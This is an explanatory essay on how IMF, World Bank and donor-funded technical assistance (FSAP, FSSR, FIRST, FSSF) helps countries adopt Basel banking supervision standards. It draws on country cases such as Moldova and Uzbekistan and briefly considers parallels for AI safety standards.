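# Technical assistance funds and the spread of financial standards, with lessons for AI safety standards

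## Financial standards, country assessments and the offer of help

Financial standards are international rules for how governments should oversee banks, insurers and securities markets. Committees of officials write them, and the most influential committee draws its members mainly from rich and large economies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess how well countries follow the rules, and donors pay for experts to help governments fix the weaknesses the assessors find. This help, usually called technical assistance, consists of advice, drafting and hands-on work for a government agency.

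The arrangement has run for more than two decades, which makes it a useful precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety standard is a rule or agreed practice for testing, securing, monitoring or reporting on AI systems to prevent serious harm. If a few countries write these standards and the rest have to apply them, the rest may need the kind of help that bank supervisors in small countries have needed.

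### What a bank supervisor does

Banks lend out their depositors' money, and depositors have no practical way to check the loans. A bank supervisor, usually a department of the central bank or a separate agency, checks them on the depositors' behalf. It decides who may open a bank, regularly collects figures from every bank, and sends examiners to read loan files and question managers. When it finds a bank breaking the rules or taking reckless risks, it can order changes, impose fines or, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's licence. Other supervisors do similar work for insurers and for share and bond markets.

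A man who controls a bank may also own a construction company, and the bank may lend the company money on terms that no stranger would get. If the company fails, the bank loses its depositors' money. Principle 20 of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) deals with such loans to "related parties". The term covers a bank's major shareholders, its directors and senior managers, their close families and their other business interests. It also covers beneficial owners, the people who own or control a shareholding, whoever's name is on the register.

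Under Principle 20, a supervisor must make banks deal with all these people at arm's length. The bank's board has to approve the larger deals in advance, and directors with a conflict of interest must take no part in the decision. The law or the supervisor must also cap such lending, or else make the bank take collateral against it or deduct it from capital. The supervisor must regularly review the totals. These rules are hard to carry out, though few people would argue against them.

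### Who writes the rules, and for whom

The Basel Committee brings together banking regulators and central bankers from the G20 economies and some other countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Basel Committee Bolsters Rules for Supervising Banks, Non-Bank Sector* (2024). It published its Core Principles in 1997. It has since updated them three times, and there are now 29, as the Financial Stability Institute's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets out.

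The Basel Committee's counterparts are the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) for insurance and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities markets. Both publish their own core principles, and both admit supervisors from far more countries than the Basel Committee does. The Basel Committee is therefore the clearest example of a standard-setting club, a body with limited membership that expects countries outside it to apply its rules.

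The Basel Committee expects its members to apply the full Basel Framework, which includes detailed rules on capital and liquidity, to their internationally active banks. The Core Principles are less detailed but apply to every bank in every jurisdiction. The Committee's reason is that a weak banking system in any country, developing or developed, can threaten stability both at home and abroad. It still expects less of a country with a few simple deposit-taking banks than of one that is home to large global banks.

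Outsiders have some say in the text. The group that reviews the principles includes non-member countries and regional bodies of supervisors, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consults the public before it finishes a revision. In April 2024 more than 220 central bankers and supervisors from over 90 jurisdictions met in Basel and endorsed the latest version, as Conventus Law reported. The Committee goes further, saying that the "vast majority of countries" have endorsed the principles and committed to implementing them in full. This is limited consent, because supervisors cannot bind the parliaments that would have to change the law, and a delegate at a two-day conference could hardly reopen a text that had been in preparation for two years.

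Another, more practical reason to follow the principles is that the IMF and World Bank assess countries against them.

### How an assessment runs

The IMF and World Bank assess countries through the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), an in-depth review of a country's financial system. They started it in May 1999 as a voluntary programme, according to their *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2003). The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* reports that 157 jurisdictions had completed at least one assessment by November 2021. In developing and emerging countries, the IMF assesses stability and the World Bank assesses longer-term development, while in advanced economies the IMF works alone.

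In 2010 the IMF made the programme's stability assessments mandatory for the 25 jurisdictions that mattered most to global finance. In 2021 it extended the list to 47, each due for review every five or ten years. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, all others may still decline, so on paper the requirement applies to big financial centres and not to small countries.

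A separate exercise produces a Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC), which grades or describes how far a country follows one particular standard. A ROSC is voluntary for every jurisdiction, including those that cannot refuse the FSAP itself, as IMF staff confirm in *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*.

In a typical banking ROSC, the supervisor assesses itself against the principles one or two months before the visit and sends in the result. One or two outside assessors then join the FSAP team for a mission of about two weeks. For Principle 20, they would first check whether the law defines related parties and whether the definition covers family members and hidden owners. They would then ask to see how examiners search for loans to related parties, and what the supervisor did to banks that broke the limit. The Committee tells assessors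 that they must judge whether the law is applied, not just whether it exists.

Assessors give a country one of four grades on each principle. "Compliant" means that the country meets all the essential criteria without significant deficiencies, and "largely compliant" means that the shortcomings are minor. "Materially non-compliant" means that there are severe shortcomings despite formal rules, typically where practice is weak. "Non-compliant" means that there has been no substantive implementation, or that supervision is manifestly ineffective. The Committee admits that the gap between the two middle grades is wide and says this is deliberate, to force assessors to commit themselves. A country with a good statute on related parties that no examiner has ever used would probably be graded materially non-compliant.

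The authorities can comment on the detailed assessment and correct factual errors. The main findings go to the IMF's Executive Board in a Financial System Stability Assessment, which the IMF presumes the country will agree to publish. The recommendations are advisory, but the IMF says its staff must check on them in later FSAPs and in Article IV consultations (the IMF's regular reviews of each member's economy) and tell the Board what has happened.

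### A finding without the means to act on it

In Moldova in 2014, a supervisor could do little with a bad grade. FSAP assessors visited that February and March and found a banking system that a handful of people appeared to control. Five of the six largest banks reportedly formed two groups. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova Financial System Stability Assessment* (2016) described severe risks and concealed lending to connected parties, the danger that Principle 20 addresses. Among many other recommendations, the assessors called for the National Bank of Moldova to find out within six months who ultimately owned the banks.

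The National Bank had been trying for years to find out who owned the country's banks. Buyers had often acquired stakes of just under 5 percent, which did not require its vetting. For some of the largest banks, it did not know who the ultimate owners were, so it could not tell which borrowers were related to them. Banks also did not report figures for their groups as a whole, and the National Bank's staff did much of the desk analysis by hand.

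The law was also weak. In October 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that any court could suspend most of the National Bank's decisions while a case was pending, and an amendment that December only partly fixed this. The Ministry of Justice could rewrite the National Bank's regulations, so a new one might take a year to appear. Employees who acted in good faith had too little protection if a banker sued them, and no help with the costs. Assessors had already raised the issue of protection in 2008, but the resulting amendment was too vague to be of much use. The assessors also thought the National Bank had too few staff for both inspections and desk work, and an examination report could take up to a year.

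So the National Bank could have agreed with the whole assessment and still been unable to carry out most of it. Only parliament could grant some of what it needed, and other things, such as honest courts, would take far longer than six months to establish. Moldova suffered a banking crisis later that year.

Missing capacity was only part of the problem. The assessors also found that the National Bank had not used its existing powers forcefully enough against repeat offenders, and they suspected that fear of lawsuits was part of the reason. Outside experts can draft a statute, but they can do much less for an agency that is reluctant to use it.

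Bank oversight has improved a good deal since. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova Financial System Stability Assessment* (2026) reports that the authorities have re-identified the banks' ultimate owners, barred the Ministry of Justice from interfering in bank regulation and put more resources into supervision. The IMF has provided technical assistance since 2016, according to its *Republic of Moldova Financial Sector Stability Review*, but Moldova was also borrowing from the IMF and preparing to join the European Union, so it is hard to say how much the assistance contributed. The 2026 assessment also reports a problem that should concern donors, which is that supervision staffing still falls short of the National Bank's own targets even though the budget has money for it.

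Rich countries get bad findings too. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) reported significant legal gaps that hinder the Swiss supervisor. But Switzerland can hire its own lawyers and examiners, so whether it closes those gaps depends mostly on politics. The case for assistance rests on countries that might want to comply but cannot.

### Four ways a standard spreads

Countries sometimes adopt a rule they had little part in writing because their officials come to think it is right. An assessment can help persuade them. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2005) summarises feedback in which authorities in high-income countries with global financial systems valued the FSAP mainly as an independent check-up, while poorer countries also valued it as a way of finding gaps. Imitation requires less conviction. A government copies a rule because its neighbours or competitors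 have it and it does not want to stand out. Published grades encourage this, despite what the Basel Committee says about not ranking countries by them.

A penalty makes a country worse off if it refuses a standard. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, has a process for dealing with "non-cooperating" jurisdictions, which the IMF stresses is outside its own policy framework. An inducement instead offers a benefit for adopting the standard. The distinction can blur, because a loan that comes with policy commitments (which the IMF calls conditionality) is an inducement to a country that could do without the money but close to a penalty if the country needs it.

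Technical assistance belongs mainly with the inducements, but it makes adopting Principle 20 easier rather than rewarding a government for doing so, as a cash payment would. For example, a lawyer might draft the definition of related parties, or an experienced examiner might sit with local staff while they trace a loan through several companies back to a shareholder. A government that doesn't intend to use the law gains little from such help. Technical assistance also involves some persuasion, since an adviser who teaches people how to supervise banks will have views on why it matters. The IMF groups technical assistance with training under the label "capacity development". Technical assistance deals with one agency's own problems, while training includes classroom courses for officials from a dozen countries.

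The offer of help is nearly as old as the FSAP. The Basel Committee invites donors to use the Core Principles in assisting individual countries. In their 2003 review, the IMF and World Bank promised continued assistance to "countries wishing to address" the problems assessors had found, and noted that developing, emerging and transition countries had already asked for a substantial amount. Two years later they conceded that the follow-up "could still be more systematic". By then donors had a dedicated fund for this follow-up, the Financial Sector Reform and Strengthening Initiative (FIRST), launched in 2002. The IMF's Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF), for poorer and fragile states, followed in 2017.

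The 2003 promise assumes that countries want to reform before they are offered help, but the order may be reversed. A small country that knows the IMF will return to check might accept an adviser for the same reason it accepted the standard, which is that refusing looked unwise. Did the assistance make adoption more voluntary, or did it only reduce the cost of adopting standards that countries would have adopted anyway? What would a comparable offer have to include for countries adopting AI safety standards, where the agency meant to receive the help may not exist yet?

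## Turning an assessment finding into a request for help

An FSAP gives a government a list of recommendations, but a provider of technical assistance can't send an expert to work on all of them. Someone first has to rank the recommendations by importance, decide the order in which to carry them out, and judge how much the agency can take on. The government then has to agree to a plan, and an organisation has to accept responsibility for each part of it.

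The most important reform may have to wait for a lesser one, so a ranking of reforms by importance can differ from the order in which they should be carried out. In Moldova, finding the banks' real owners was the most important task, but examiners who feared lawsuits needed legal protection before they confronted powerful shareholders. Anyone planning the help would have had to account for that order and for the National Bank's shortage of staff, and then find one person to draft the law and another to train the examiners.

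### What early assessments left out

In 2006 the IMF's evaluation office published a study of the FSAP that included a close review of 25 countries. The evaluators looked for a ranking of the main recommendations, some indication of the order in which to carry them out, and a judgement of the country's capacity to do so. They did not expect assessors to write a blueprint for assistance. The table gives the number of countries in which they found each element. "Low-income" means the country could borrow from the IMF's lending facility for poor countries.

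| Country group | Countries | Full ranking | Partial ranking | Little or no ranking | Order given | Capacity judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Emerging | 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Low-income | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 25 | 3 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

Assessors fully ranked their main recommendations in only three of 25 countries, and set an order for carrying them out in eight. The four low-income countries probably most needed outside help. None of them received a full ranking or a sequence, although assessors had considered the capacity of three. Four countries are too few to support a conclusion about poor countries in general, but the results for the 15 emerging economies were not much better.

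In Egypt and Kazakhstan, the evaluators worried that assessors had labelled so many recommendations as priorities that the authorities would be unable to cope. The Dominican Republic had a banking crisis less than a year after its FSAP, and a workable plan emerged only when it negotiated a loan with the IMF. The evaluators' model was Chile, where assessors had ranked and sequenced the recommendations well and had also judged the country's capacity. Chile could also coordinate its donors itself. Countries with weak financial agencies usually could not, so they depended most on getting a good plan from the assessors.

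The IMF Independent Evaluation Office and its World Bank counterpart surveyed the authorities of every country that had completed an FSAP by early 2005, and 45 of the 76 they could reach replied. When asked to name the three areas where the FSAP had been least useful, 58 percent of respondents included identifying assistance needs, more than chose any other area.

Of the same officials, 67 percent agreed that assessors had prioritised the recommendations, and 94 percent agreed that the recommendations were clear. The 67 percent figure seems inconsistent with what the evaluators found in the 25 countries. Among the IMF staff in charge of regular country reviews, only half agreed that the recommendations were prioritised, and a third disagreed. Perhaps officials and evaluators meant different things by "prioritised". An assessor who marks 20 recommendations as urgent has set priorities of a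 sort, but a small agency still won't know where to begin. An official can also understand that inspections must improve without knowing what kind of expert to ask for.

The complaint had become less common by 2009. The IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009) describes a new survey in which about 35 percent of the authorities named assistance needs among the least useful areas. Only 44 percent of those reporting on a first assessment thought the recommendations were well prioritised, compared with 65 percent of those reporting on an update. Assessors may have improved with practice, but countries that asked for a second FSAP probably had a higher opinion of the first one than countries that did not. The 2006 evaluators had also found the ranking of recommendations inadequate in most of the 11 updates they read.

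### Who supplied the help

The IMF's evaluators reported that only 13 percent of the authorities in the 2005 survey agreed that they had received support from other international institutions or donors to implement the recommendations. Some of the rest may have had help from the IMF itself, which the question left out, and some came from rich countries that would hardly have asked for any. The figure is still low for a programme whose sponsors had promised continued assistance.

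The IMF's own follow-up grew fast from almost nothing. Its monetary and financial department supplied 1.1 person-years of FSAP-related assistance in fiscal year 2000 and 14.7 in 2005 (a person-year is one expert working for a year), and the share of the department's assistance that was FSAP-related rose from 1.3 percent to 18.4 percent. About 80 countries had completed an FSAP by early 2005, so an equal split of that year's assistance would have given each about two months of one expert's time. The evaluators concluded that the FSAP's impact would depend even more on how well other donors could use it.

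The evaluators also checked whether the IMF's help matched what the assessors had recommended. The IMF had helped 14 of the 25 countries, and its help matched the recommendations reasonably well in all of them except India and Tunisia. The evaluators admitted that this was a fairly easy test, since almost any project will match something on a long, unranked list. Some countries had asked for help with methods of measuring risk, rather than with any particular recommendation.

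Other donors had trouble finding out what countries needed. An initial FSAP cost the IMF and World Bank about $668,000 on average, and donors lacked the resources for research on that scale. They could usually read only the published summaries, which might appear long after the assessors' first visit. A donor considering a particular project sometimes saw the relevant passage of the full report, but could not tell whether another project mattered more. Even FIRST, the fund donors had set up to pay for FSAP follow-up, struggled to get the information it needed.

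The IMF's remedy was a four-person meeting between the IMF and World Bank staff members who had led the assessment and the manager responsible for assistance at each institution. They would identify possible areas for help, suggest who should take the lead, and then contact the country's authorities and other donors. Only a few such meetings had taken place by the time of the evaluation. The procedure could prevent the two institutions from sending experts to do the same job, but it brought the country into the discussion rather late.

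Better planning would have removed only some of the obstacles to reform. In the 2005 survey, 28 percent of authorities cited disagreement with recommendations as a major reason for not implementing them, and 17 percent cited a lack of political support. Fewer blamed difficulty in setting priorities (14 percent) or the number of recommendations (8 percent). Only 14 World Bank country directors took part in the survey, but half of them blamed weak political support and 36 percent cited each of the two planning problems, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. Officials may prefer to say that they disagreed with a recommendation than that they could not manage it. But if they really do disagree, sending an adviser is premature, so an assistance plan needs the authorities' agreement as well as a sensible order.

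### Whether assessors should become advisers

At the time of the 2006 evaluation, the IMF barred the leader of an FSAP team from taking part in later technical assistance to the same country. It did not want assessors to be influenced by the chance to create demand for their own advice. For example, an expert on deposit insurance who hopes for a follow-up assignment has a reason to find fault with a country's deposit insurance.

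This rule disrupted continuity. A number of officials told the evaluators that they had spent weeks explaining their country's problems to one expert and then had to start again with another. From early 2005 the IMF asked FSAP team leaders to write a handover note setting out the main recommendations and priorities, but it did not want them to design a programme of help in the note or assess the country's capacity to implement one. The evaluators considered this assessment essential to planning assistance, and the team leader was well placed to make it.

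The rule also left other members of an FSAP team free to return as advisers, and they sometimes did. The IMF still both diagnosed the problems and supplied some of the help. The World Bank had no such rule, and in several of the 25 countries later assistance or lending was discussed during the FSAP itself.

The IMF was stricter in the opposite direction. Someone who had led an assistance mission could not later lead an FSAP to the same country. The evaluators thought this rule well justified, and it is easier to defend because a former adviser would be judging the results of their own advice, and the IMF's Board and other outsiders rely on that judgement. When a former assessor becomes an adviser, the main danger is that the country gets help it does not need, but the country can refuse. This safeguard is weaker if the government does not feel free to turn down an IMF proposal.

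### The Financial Sector Stability Review

The IMF later developed a review whose whole purpose is to plan assistance. This is the Financial Sector Stability Review (FSSR), which it offers to low- and lower-middle-income countries and to fragile states, mostly with money from the FSSF. The IMF's *Financial Sector Stability Fund FY2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the process, which runs as follows:

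1. IMF staff make a scoping visit and then a longer main visit. During these they look for gaps in the authorities' ability to identify, monitor and contain risks to the financial system.
2. IMF statisticians check whether the country's financial data are good enough for this work.
3. The team turns the gaps into a work plan, a ranked and ordered set of assistance activities.
4. The IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department develops a follow-up project in consultation with the authorities, the IMF's own country team, the World Bank and other providers.

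A committee of donors and IMF representatives oversees the fund and endorses its spending. In the last of these steps, the department also decides who will do the work. It may send headquarters staff, hire experts for short visits, or place a resident adviser who works inside the central bank or supervisor for months or years.

Somalia's review shows how a plan can start from a country's own intentions. The IMF team chose areas for assistance that fitted the five-year strategy the central bank had just launched. It advised the authorities to prioritize several laws that would extend the central bank's supervisory powers. Somalia also needed regulations, supervisory manuals and basic training for supervisors.

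The link between diagnosis and help is tighter than it was in the early FSAPs. The IMF carried out 26 FSSRs during the fund's first phase, from 2017 to 2024. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Stability Fund Phase I Key Achievements Report* (2025), follow-up projects were approved for all of these countries except Bangladesh and Nicaragua. This slightly overstates the progress, since IMF staff were still finalising the plans for Papua New Guinea and Somalia in June 2025. Nor is it fair to compare this record with that of the early FSAPs, after which the IMF helped 14 of 25 countries, because some of those 25 were rich and a government that agrees to an FSSR knows it is being offered help.

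The FSSR largely removes the separation between assessors and advisers. One department diagnoses the problem, designs the project and manages the follow-up. The IMF has since changed the process so that the leader of the FSSR team also helps judge the agency's capacity before anyone designs the project. This restores the continuity that officials missed, but it also brings back the risk that experts will recommend more of their own services. The authorities can object to a plan they do not want and donors can decline to fund it, but both depend heavily on the IMF for information.

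### Uzbekistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Uzbekistan began ambitious economic reforms in 2017. The government wanted to own and fund less of the financial sector, and to rely more on private money. This made it more important for the authorities to spot trouble early, but in 2021 the central bank had no way to analyse risks to the financial system as a whole.

The IMF published its FSSR report on Uzbekistan in December 2020. It agreed a work plan with the authorities 12 months later, in December 2021, and the first activity under the plan followed in March 2022, 15 months after the report. The pandemic delayed the fund's work in many countries and may explain part of the wait. The wait since the diagnosis itself was longer, because the team did its work before the report was published.

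The plan covered macroprudential policy (rules that protect the financial system as a whole rather than any single bank), stress testing (officials' estimates of how banks would cope with a severe shock), and emergency liquidity assistance (central bank loans to sound banks that have run short of cash). These areas are narrower than the subjects of a full FSAP, and each is a task that a specialist can take on.

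The IMF matched the form of help to the task. It placed a resident adviser in the financial stability department of Uzbekistan's central bank for almost two years to work on macroprudential policy. It used short-term experts and headquarters staff for stress testing and emergency lending, starting with a remote mission because of travel restrictions. It also checked its plans with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and several central banks that were already advising Uzbekistan, to avoid duplicating work.

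According to the IMF, the project went as planned. The central bank adopted a set of macroprudential policy documents, began publishing a financial stability report and improved its stress tests. It also obtained a detailed regulation on emergency loans, covering topics such as collateral and how to check that a bank is solvent. The adviser left in April 2024, a final stress-testing mission took place in June, and the project ended in August.

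The IMF wrote this account for the donors who paid for the work. It lists the creation of Uzbekistan's financial stability department among the results that its projects supported, but it dates the department to 2021, before the follow-up project's first activity. The FSSR or earlier IMF advice may have encouraged the central bank to set up the department, but the follow-up project can hardly have done so.

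The Democratic Republic of the Congo agreed its plan in half the time. The IMF published the FSSR report in September 2022 and agreed the plan with the authorities in March 2023. Work began in the fiscal year that started that May, so the first help arrived between eight and 19 months after the report. In the West Bank and Gaza, the first help arrived only seven months after the report, although the IMF had made its diagnosis seven months before the report came out.

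| | Report published | Plan agreed | Help began | Months from report to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | December 2020 | December 2021 | March 2022 | 15 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | September 2022 | March 2023 | Between May 2023 and April 2024 | 8 to 19 |
| West Bank and Gaza | May 2019 | Not stated | December 2019 | 7 |

Three cases are too few to establish a normal waiting time. A year may be reasonable for planning a new department, where the authorities can use some of that time to change the plan, but it would be far too slow for an emergency. The assessors in Moldova wanted the banks' owners identified within six months, and at that point in Uzbekistan's process, the authorities and the IMF had not yet agreed who should help.

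The Congolese plan was also broader than the Uzbek one, so it needed more providers. Its five areas ranged from bank supervision to financial inclusion and the role of gender in financial stability. A resident adviser worked on financial stability. An adviser from one of the IMF's regional centres, which serve groups of neighbouring countries, helped to review banking rules, including those on loans to related parties. The Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, joined a mission on gender equality at the central bank. The World Bank was already working on insurance supervision, so the IMF coordinated with it to avoid overlap. The central bank opened its financial stability department in September 2024, two years after the report. The authorities had another reason to act, because the IMF had made better supervision a commitment under its loan to the country.

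### How much help an agency can use

The FSSR gave countries a ranking and a sequence, but the IMF still struggled to judge how much work an agency could manage. In 2023 independent evaluators of the fund praised its design and supported its renewal. They also urged the IMF to take more account of the recipient's "absorption capacity", meaning how much help its staff can use, and of how long reforms were likely to take. The IMF's own evaluation office had found much the same weakness in many of the early FSAPs 17 years before.

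IMF staff repeatedly found that some agencies had too few people, or lost them soon after training them. In others, nobody had clearly assigned responsibility for the new work, or senior managers were slow to make decisions. Even an excellent stress test designed by an adviser is of little use if the only two people who know how to run it have left.

The IMF now sends staff to check an agency's capacity before they design a follow-up project, and it normally limits each project to two or three areas. Burundi's project has three, and Zimbabwe's latest one covers only bank regulation and supervision. The evaluators had also advised the IMF not to commit all the money at the start. If a project goes well and the country wants more, the IMF can revise it and ask the donors to approve the next part.

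Smaller projects should suit small agencies better, but it is too early to know whether they will achieve more. An agency may want a reform and still have no staff free to meet the experts. In Nepal, for example, the IMF trained bank supervisors in September 2024 but could not deliver the other activities it had planned because the authorities were not available. According to the IMF, the authorities said that the recommendations were still a priority but that they had limited capacity to absorb help.

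The IMF has proposed four conditions for giving a country a second, narrower diagnosis. The authorities must ask for it, there must be strong evidence that they acted on the earlier advice, the country's financial oversight must have changed significantly since the first review, and IMF staff must judge that more work is warranted. Kosovo was the first country to qualify. These conditions direct help towards governments that have shown they will use it, which is sensible if money is short. But they could also exclude an agency that had too few staff to follow the earlier advice, unless someone first finds out why it did not act.

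Even a well-sized plan needs funding before it can start. In Burundi, the IMF had to pay for the first missions from its own budget because of delays in finalising the funding proposal.

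## Raising the money and deciding who gets it

The IMF could pay for Burundi's first missions because it spends part of its own budget on technical assistance. Donors pay for much of the rest, and most recipients pay nothing. Central banks get experts they could not otherwise afford, but donors strongly influence what those experts work on and where they go.

### How a multi-donor fund works

A donor can pay for assistance on its own by signing an agreement with the IMF that specifies the countries or subjects it wants to support. The IMF then provides the assistance. Japan, the IMF's first outside donor and still its largest in 2021, gives over 90 percent of its contributions this way, according to Stedman (2022), *The IMF and Capacity Development*, a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office.

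In a multi-donor fund such as the FSSF, several donors pay into one account. The IMF writes a programme document setting out the fund's aims and the kinds of country it will serve. Each donor then signs a letter of understanding and transfers its contribution, often years before the IMF spends it. By April 2020 the FSSF's donors had paid in $24.0 million, while the IMF had spent only $8.0 million. The pandemic delayed some of the work. Early payment also lets the IMF hire a resident adviser for two years without worrying that a donor's parliament will cut the second year's money.

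More than 90 countries are eligible for the FSSF. After the IMF's reviews, the fund's steering committee approves the list of countries that will receive follow-up projects, according to the IMF's *The Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF)*. The committee meets once a year to endorse a work plan for the next 12 to 18 months, and checks progress halfway through the year.

The committee's decisions vary widely in size. In 2025 the IMF asked it to endorse a $13.6 million work plan and, as a separate item, the replacement of one statistics workshop with another. The IMF also asked it to let the fund keep working in Kosovo, which was about to drop off the list of fragile states. The committee presumably agreed, because the IMF has since completed its new diagnosis of Kosovo.

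The World Bank attends as an observer. Recipient countries have no seats alongside the donors and the IMF, although they sit on the committees of many of the IMF's regional centres. A central bank can ask for help and object to the plan the IMF proposes, but it has no say in whether its request takes priority over another country's.

The IMF adds a 7 percent management fee to what it spends from the fund, which came to $1.9 million of the $29.7 million spent in the FSSF's first phase. The World Bank charges 12 percent on projects it carries out itself, but the two fees cover different things, because the IMF bills donors separately for managing projects and checking the quality of its experts' work.

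Even with the fee, donors do not cover the full cost. From fiscal year 2012 to 2021 (fiscal years end in April), they paid for about 60 percent of the IMF's direct work with countries, but only about 17 percent of the management and administration behind it. Some IMF staff thought the institution should recover more from donors. The argument against full recovery, as Stedman gives it, is that an IMF with none of its own money at stake would be closer to a contractor working for donors than a partner with its own aims.

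### FIRST

FIRST, a joint fund of the World Bank and the IMF launched in 2002, was an earlier attempt to organise this kind of help. Donors supplied all the money. By September 2015 it had spent over $135 million on more than 680 projects in more than 120 countries, according to the World Bank. That is an average of about $0.2 million a project and between five and six projects a country.

A project of that size can pay for a lawyer to draft a banking law, or for an expert to make several short visits. It is less likely to change how examiners work, because that takes longer. Small projects also need careful selection, which was hard because the fund struggled to get the assessors' findings.

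FIRST later began to pay for longer programmes. The World Bank said this was because countries needed more comprehensive support. The new programmes dealt with financial stability, wider access to financial services, and market development. Only financial stability is close to the original idea of fixing what assessors had found in bank supervision, though FSAPs in developing countries do cover the other two.

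The World Bank also claimed that since 2007 FIRST's projects had helped to bring in over $900 million from other donors and development agencies. It made this claim while promoting the fund, and some of those donors would surely have paid for reforms in the same countries anyway. But even if FIRST was responsible for only a tenth of the money, that would be $90 million, two thirds of what FIRST itself had spent.

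Donors seem to have thought well of FIRST. In 2011, outside evaluators reviewed the work of the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which runs Switzerland's aid for financial reform, and recommended that SECO support FIRST's next phase (SECO 2011).

Tajikistan is an example of how FIRST's money fitted in with other help. In 2015, FSAP assessors found weaknesses in the country's interconnected lending (close to the problem that Principle 20 addresses), the governance of its state-owned banks, and its rules for dealing with failing banks. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Addressing Country-Level Fiscal and Financial Sector Vulnerabilities* describes how the World Bank turned to FIRST, among other short-term sources, to pay for the follow-up. In 2016, the World Bank began preparing a series of loans to support public finance reforms, but dropped them over doubts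 about the direction of reform. Help for the central bank continued because the government found technical work less controversial, and in 2019 the World Bank began another round of assistance.

The results were poor. Tajikistan postponed the restructuring of its state-owned banks indefinitely, and the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rated the World Bank Group's contribution to reducing the country's risks as low. FIRST can't fairly be blamed, since it supplied only part of the help and the government was reluctant to make the hardest reforms. Switzerland has since paid for the follow-up to an FSSR in Tajikistan, including a resident adviser. At least three sources of money have therefore supported financial reform in Tajikistan within about a decade, and each new project had to be negotiated separately.

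FIRST was no longer active by 2022. At that time the World Bank was trying to merge its more than 1,000 trust funds. They supported about 550 programmes, and the Bank hoped to reduce the number of programmes to 72. The Bank's nearest successor to FIRST is probably Finance for Development, a trust fund whose partnership council the IMF attends.

Donors to a merged fund can still earmark their money, which means reserving it for a particular country or purpose. Austria uses Finance for Development to pay for a World Bank unit that advises governments in Europe and Central Asia on financial stability, according to the World Bank's *FinSAC 2025 Review*. Small donors had told World Bank staff they feared losing sight of their own priorities in a larger pool, and an arrangement like Austria's avoids that.

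### Who pays for the FSSF

Nine donors contributed $28.8 million to the FSSF's first phase, or about $4 million a year, compared with roughly $10 million a year for FIRST up to 2015. The table shows who paid, which of them had signed up for the second phase by April 2025, and which have a central bank or regulator on the Basel Committee.

| Donor | Phase I contribution ($ million) | Signed for Phase II by April 2025 | On the Basel Committee |
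|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.5 | No | Yes |
| Sweden | 4.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | 3.6 | No | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| China | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2.6 | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| European Investment Bank | 1.2 | No | No |
| South Korea | None | Yes | Yes |

No donor gave more than 16 percent of the total, so none could have threatened to close the fund by leaving. By contrast, a project with only one donor usually ends when that donor leaves. In Nigeria, according to Stedman, the IMF had to withdraw a resident adviser when the money earmarked for the post ran out.

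The IMF spent $11.4 million of the FSSF's money on follow-up projects in 15 countries and territories. The average was about $0.8 million, but the nine projects with a resident adviser cost about $1.0 million each and the other six about $0.4 million. A few of the 15 projects continued into the second phase, so they will cost more in the end. The most expensive project, in Sierra Leone, cost $1.3 million. FIRST's typical project cost about a fifth as much as an FSSF project with an adviser.

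Most of the remaining money paid for the diagnostic reviews and financial statistics. The statistics work cost $6.9 million and reached far more countries than the follow-up projects, because much of it consisted of short missions and workshops.

A government that cares about a particular country can also finance projects there outside the fund. Switzerland contributed to the FSSF but separately financed the follow-up projects in Vietnam and Tajikistan. It had been supporting Vietnamese banking reform since before the FSSF existed. SECO said in 2011 that it could shape a programme much more easily when Switzerland had its own account at the IMF than when it was one of many donors. It also had more influence on subjects where others recognised its expertise, and in funds where it was a major donor.

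The evaluators urged SECO to put a reasonable share of its money into its own projects, partly for control and visibility. SECO refused to change the balance between these and shared funds because it didn't have enough staff to design and monitor more projects of its own. A shared fund gives a small aid agency less influence but also less work.

### When the donors also write the rules

Every government that has paid into the FSSF has a central bank or regulator on the Basel Committee, though the United States, Japan and France are on the Committee and are not donors to the fund. Still, a bank supervisor in Burundi or Nepal is adopting principles written largely by officials from rich and large economies, with help that some of the same governments have approved.

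Supervisors and central bankers represent their countries in Basel, while aid money tends to come from ministries or agencies such as SECO. Aid officials also care whether a standard spreads, because they have to show results. SECO admitted that pressure from the Swiss parliament and public influenced the goals it set. A new regulation is easier to show than an improvement in a bank examiner's ability to spot bad loans.

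The FSSF's targets in its first phase suggest that this matters. One result the IMF wanted was for banks to have strong capital and liquidity, which it measured by whether a country had written Basel II or Basel III, the Committee's detailed rules on these subjects, into its laws and regulations. This is a poor measure, because a country could pass the rules without any bank becoming safer, or have well-capitalised banks under a simpler regime.

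The indicator also went further than the Basel Committee, which expects only its own members to apply the full Basel Framework. Donors were paying for assistance under a target that counted applying the full rules as a sign of success in some of the world's poorest countries.

The IMF has since shifted the emphasis. In its 2025 list for the fund, the outcomes for bank supervision include whether supervisors have the capacity to do their work and can deal early with unsafe practices, but do not mention Basel II or III. The project topics also make it hard to argue that donors used the fund mainly to export their own rules. Only 42 percent of the follow-up missions in the first phase were about regulation and supervision. The others covered areas such as stress testing, emergency lending and closing failed banks, which a country may want help with whatever it thinks of Basel.

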